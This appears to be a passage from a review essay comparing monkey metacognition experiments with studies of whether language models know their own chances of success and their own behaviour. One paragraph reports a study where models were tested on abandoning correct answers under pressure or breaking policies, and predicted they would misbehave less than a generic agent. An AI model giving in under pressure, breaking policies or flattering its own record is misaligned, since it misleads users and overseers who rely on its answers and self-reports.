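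Beating the observer still doesn't show that a performer's confidence is based on information about itself. In the earlier example with Gaussian noise, the true signal was +1 or −1 and the performer received a noisy version, $x$. Suppose an observer knows the true signal and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Before the performer answers, the observer can only predict an 84% chance of a correct answer on every trial, which gives an AUC of 0.5. A performer who is more confident when $x$ is further from zero has an AUC of 0.80. The performer does better because only it sees $x$, but $x$ is evidence about the signal, not about the performer.

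Singh and colleagues therefore treat privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection. Changing who performs the task can rule out D, but not the risk account, in which a monkey has a private impression of the world and no thoughts about that impression.

### Changing what the monkey remembers

An experimenter can also change the performer by changing the state of the same individual. Hampton considers the link between confidence and success most convincing when the experimenter controls what the subject knows, as he did in his 2001 experiment by including trials without a picture. The monkeys declined most of these trials, so they weren't following a fixed rating of how hard the test was, although the missing picture was a public cue.

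The monkeys' higher accuracy on accepted tests than on forced ones is better evidence, but some pictures may be easier to remember than others, and a monkey could have learned to accept tests on those. An experimenter could check this by giving two monkeys the same series of pictures and delays. If each monkey's choices predicted its own success better than the other monkey's success, memorable pictures could not be the whole explanation.

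Hampton tentatively concluded in 2009 that introspection was the most likely explanation of the 2001 result, and wrote in 2019 that some monkey metacognition appears to be based on introspection of private mental states.

In *With his memory magnetically erased, a monkey knows he is uncertain* (2010), Washburn and colleagues interfered directly with a rhesus monkey's memory. The monkey had to remember images shown to one side of its visual field, which one half of the brain processes first. When the researchers applied magnetic pulses to that half, the monkey recognised fewer images and used the uncertain response significantly more than in the control conditions.

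This is a neat way to rule out D, because nothing about the images indicated that the trial had become harder. It also avoids the problem of the missing picture. But magnetic pulses click and can make muscles twitch, so the result depends on control conditions that feel the same to the monkey. The test also used only one monkey. And if the pulses left it without a strong inclination towards any answer, the 2008 model from Smith's group would also predict more declining.

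Cai and colleagues found nearly the opposite effect with pulses to the prefrontal cortex, which left accuracy unchanged but made waiting times less informative. Those pulses seem to have impaired the monitoring, whereas disrupting the memory changed what there was to monitor.

### Twenty models and one scale of difficulty

Experimenters can easily change the performer when testing language models, by giving the same questions to many models. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, did this with 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They use *individuated metacognition* to mean a model's ability to assess its own chances on a particular question without attempting it, in a way specific to that model.

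Moran and Whiting used six benchmarks with between 421 and 1,000 questions each. Three tested mostly knowledge: MMLU-Pro, LegalBench, and a version of SQuAD without the Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. The other three were MATH, Omni-MATH (olympiad problems), and SciCode (scientific programming). For each question, they asked a model whether it could answer, and it replied yes or no. On most benchmarks, they also asked models that had succeeded with extra information whether they could have succeeded without it.

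They first looked at whether the models found the same questions hard. Ordinary correlations are misleading here. Suppose two models rank 100 questions in exactly the same order of difficulty, but one says yes to the easiest 90 and the other to the easiest 10. The correlation between their answers is only 0.11. Moran and Whiting therefore used the *tetrachoric correlation*, which works like this:

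1. Assume that each model has a hidden, continuous sense of how easy a question is, which follows a normal distribution.
2. Assume that the model says yes when this sense is above some threshold, which can differ between models.
3. Estimate how strongly the hidden quantities must correlate to produce the observed pattern of yeses and noes.

Moran and Whiting then used factor analysis to see how much of the variation a single scale could explain. On SQuAD, one scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence across the 20 models. The models mostly rated the same questions as hard, but differed in how hard a question had to be before they answered no. One scale also dominated on MMLU-Pro and LegalBench, but less strongly. On the maths and programming benchmarks, the data didn't fit the analysis's assumption of normal distributions, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

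The shared scale was only a fair guide to real difficulty. On SQuAD, a question's position on the confidence scale correlated at 0.59 with its position on a similar scale for performance. Without the questions on which nearly all models were right, wrong, confident or unconfident, the correlation fell to 0.23. So the models are a rather poor version of D. Their confidence picks out the trivial and the hopeless questions but is a weak guide to the difficulty of the rest.

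### Whether the more confident model does better

The most direct test of self-knowledge in the study compares two models at a time. It checks, for example, whether Claude is more likely to answer a question correctly when it predicts that it can and Gemini predicts that it can't. Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 0 when differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance. The average across pairs was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. These values are tiny, though larger than chance would produce.

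Even a small positive value doesn't require self-knowledge about particular questions. A beginner and an expert could agree completely about difficulty, with the beginner claiming to be able to solve only easy problems and the expert claiming all but the hardest. Both would be right about problems of medium difficulty, which the expert solves and the beginner doesn't. The more confident of the two does better, although each knows only how hard the problem is and roughly how good they are.

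When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH. They also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each yes-or-no prediction paired with that model's result. This simulates models that are just as good at predicting their own success but share no scale of difficulty. Tau was much higher in the shuffled data than in the real data, which suggests that nearly all of the models' accuracy in predicting their own success comes from what they have in common.

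Matching models by accuracy stops the test from measuring whether a model knows its overall ability, which is also a kind of self-knowledge. But the models don't seem to have much of this either, since their average confidence was a poor guide to their average accuracy. Models that said yes unusually often on one benchmark tended to do so on others, which looks more like a habit of saying yes than a judgment of ability. Gemini models were the most overconfident.

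Matching by accuracy is reasonable because a difference in skill can look like a difference in self-monitoring. When Servajean and Servajean had GPT-5 judge whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence, its d′ was more than twice that of the other two models they tested. A higher AUC for GPT-5's confidence on that task would not show that it monitored itself better.

### Why mathematics looked different

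On MATH, the more confident model did somewhat better even when the two were equally accurate overall. Almost all of this effect came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length, where the median tau was 0.129. There was no significant effect when both models were reasoning models or when neither was. Moran and Whiting read the responses and found that the reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could.

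They don't count this as individuated metacognition because their definition excludes attempting the question. I think this exclusion is too strict for the dispute about transfer. Hampton's main example of a private cue, the result of trying to recall a book title, also comes from attempting the task. A student who tries a problem, gets stuck and says "I can't do this" has learned something about herself.

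A model may not learn much about itself in particular from attempting a problem. If it reaches a neat solution, that is also a sign that anyone who reasons well could solve the problem. If attempts provided good private evidence, we would expect two reasoning models to differ in confidence when one got stuck and the other didn't. Moran and Whiting found no significant effect in these pairs and take this as support for their view, but strong models may have disagreed too rarely for an effect to show up.

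### What yes and no leave out

A model may answer yes whether its confidence is 51% or 99%, so a single yes or no will usually hide any private information that changes its confidence only slightly. Moran and Whiting chose the yes-or-no format because models use percentage scales in different ways. To reduce this loss of information, they ran a follow-up in which they picked a typical model for each benchmark, asked it the same confidence question 20 times with some randomness, and used the share of yeses as its confidence.

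They compared this with two outside predictors. One was the average yes-or-no confidence of all the models, and the other was a simple classifier that counted features of the question and of the model's written reasoning about its confidence, such as length and words like "maybe" and "wait". The table gives the AUC for predicting whether the model would answer correctly.

| Questions | Model | Its own confidence | All models' average | Classifier |
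|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

In every row, the average of all models did about as well as the model itself or better. This may count against privileged access, but averaging also cancels out random errors, so the average can beat a single model that has some private information. A fairer comparison would be with one other model, sampled 20 times in the same way.

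The classifier's results show that, on several benchmarks, the model's own reasoning contained useful information that its yes or no didn't reflect. Much of this information resembles agent C's hesitation, and anyone who reads the text can use it. A classifier of this kind also transferred only between similar tasks, with AUCs of 0.64 and 0.68 between the two maths benchmarks but near-chance performance between maths and factual questions.

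The study is good evidence that the estimates these models give of their chances are mostly not specific to the models, but it is much weaker evidence about what their internal activity contains.

### Models that predict their own behaviour

The best-known evidence on the other side is about behaviour, not correctness. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as "what would the second character of your answer be?" or "would you pick the even or the odd number?". The model had to reply without first writing out its answer or any reasoning. They trained one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on sets of prompts not in the training data.

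Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behavior from 33% to 49%. More importantly, models predicted themselves better than other models could predict them. Llama 3.1 70B beat GPT-4o by 17 percentage points at predicting Llama's behavior, although GPT-4o was the more capable model and had plenty of data about Llama. Llama therefore had something useful for predicting itself that GPT-4o did not get from that data.

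In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by training it on answers from a different model. The first model's predictions about itself then followed the new behaviour, even though the experimenters hadn't trained it to predict that behaviour. This resembles changing a monkey's memory and checking whether its choices change too.

The obvious explanation, which Binder and colleagues themselves suggest, is that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the second character. Singh and colleagues accept that this process would give the model privileged access, but not that it would involve the model representing its own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly holds that models are better at modelling themselves because they have access to their own learned abstractions, without necessarily being aware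 of their own processing.

These self-predictions transferred to new sets of prompts for the same kinds of question, but not to longer outputs such as stories or to related tasks such as coordinating with copies of the same model. If predicting oneself better than others can is a sign of self-direction, this signal is fairly self-directed but transfers narrowly, the opposite of D.

Newer results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which models estimated their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their word choices are) no better than they estimated another model's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that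 models' judgments of whether a sentence is grammatical match their own word probabilities no better than they match other models' probabilities.

But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models could predict a model's behaviour better from that model's own explanation than from an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. This was true even when the different model was stronger.

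*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the largest negative result. Across nine sets of tests, 12 models predicted how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure or break a policy. When a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with its behaviour. The correlation was 0.28 when the same model was asked about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when the other models' predictions about themselves were averaged. Each model's predictions fitted its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour by only 0.02. Models also predicted that they would behave badly less often than a generic AI agent would.

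Blandfort and Pawar offer a plausible reason why their result differs from Binder's. A model can compute its answer to one prompt and report a property of that answer. But no single computation contains the rate at which the model gives in to pressure over hundreds of conversations, so it can't report that rate in the same way. When Blandfort and Pawar trained each model on records of its own behaviour, it got better at the specific kind of prediction it had practised. But the training also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

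### Whether a model predicts its own correctness best

A model can predict the second character of its answer just by working out the answer, but that isn't enough to predict whether the answer is correct. So a model could have a large advantage in predicting its own behaviour without having any advantage in judging its chance of success.

*Generalized Correctness Models* compares Llama 3 70B with Qwen2.5 72B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When both models were shown Llama's response, Qwen was better than Llama at judging whether it was correct, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. To remove this advantage, the experimenters trained both models to predict whether Llama's response was correct after seeing only the question. Llama's predictions were then 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate.

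The tie in these last figures is weak evidence that Llama lacks private information. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted a correct answer would have scored about the same. This left little room for any predictor to stand out. However, the study found similar ties in other model families and without training.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suggest that agreement between models hides private information. They trained probes on the internal activity of three models as each read a question. Some probes predicted whether that model would answer correctly, and others predicted whether a different model would. On the full sets of questions, a model's own activity had little or no consistent advantage over another model's in predicting whether it would be right. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong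 on 75% to 80% of the questions, so a sign that one would succeed was usually a sign that the other would too.

Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. D would not help predict success on these questions. On three sets of factual questions, a model's own activity now predicted its success better than another model's activity did, for all three models. The advantage was small, roughly 0.02 to 0.03 in AUC. It was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, as we would expect if it depended on whether the model had retrieved the fact. There was no advantage on two sets of maths problems.

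This choice of questions puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If another model's activity contains signs of that model's own success, those signs mislead the probe whenever the two models get different results. But this disadvantage arises only if a model's activity contains information specific to its own success, which is what the test is meant to detect. So I think the result supports privileged access for facts, even if the size of the advantage is hard to interpret.

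The difference between facts and maths also makes sense. Models learn different obscure facts depending on their training, but a problem with many steps is hard for almost all of them.

The information these probes detect may never affect what a model says. Ashuach and colleagues read it from the models' activity, while Moran and Whiting asked the models directly. A model could have a private signal about its factual knowledge and still answer yes or no based on how hard the question looks.

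### When the performers are alike

Someone who thinks models do evaluate themselves can object that a shared scale is what we should expect if models are similar. If every model succeeds and fails on the same questions, "how hard is this for models?" and "how hard is this for me?" have the same answer. Write performer $i$'s chance of success on question $q$ as

$$p_{iq} = h_q + d_{iq},$$

where $h_q$ is the average chance across all performers and $d_{iq}$ is whatever is peculiar to this one. D reports $h_q$ and B reports $p_{iq}$. When $d_{iq}$ is always zero, the two agents report the same number and no comparison between performers can separate them.

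Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in which subjects a model does well on is specific to that model, so a failure to find self-knowledge there is weak evidence that models lack it. Moran and Whiting accept that when performance mostly follows one scale, confidence that follows one scale is in principle appropriate. But models are less alike on individual questions than on whole subjects. Ashuach and colleagues found that two models got different results on 20% to 25% of questions, so a model still has plenty to know about its own performance in particular. And Blandfort and Pawar found almost no self-advantage overall, even though some of their tests measured behaviour that differs greatly between models.

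Agreement between models also doesn't reveal where a signal comes from. Each model might check its own memory and find the same facts missing because all the models learned from similar text. Or they might all have learned from that text which questions people find hard. Changing what one model knows would show whether its signal depends on its own memory.

An experimenter could make two identical copies of a model and remove a random set of facts from one, without training it on anything about confidence. Both copies would then rate their chances of answering the same questions correctly. If the altered copy became less confident only about the facts it had lost, neither the wording of the questions nor a general sense of difficulty could explain the drop. If its confidence stayed the same, it would be rating the questions as D does, or basing its ratings on what the model knew before the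 removal.
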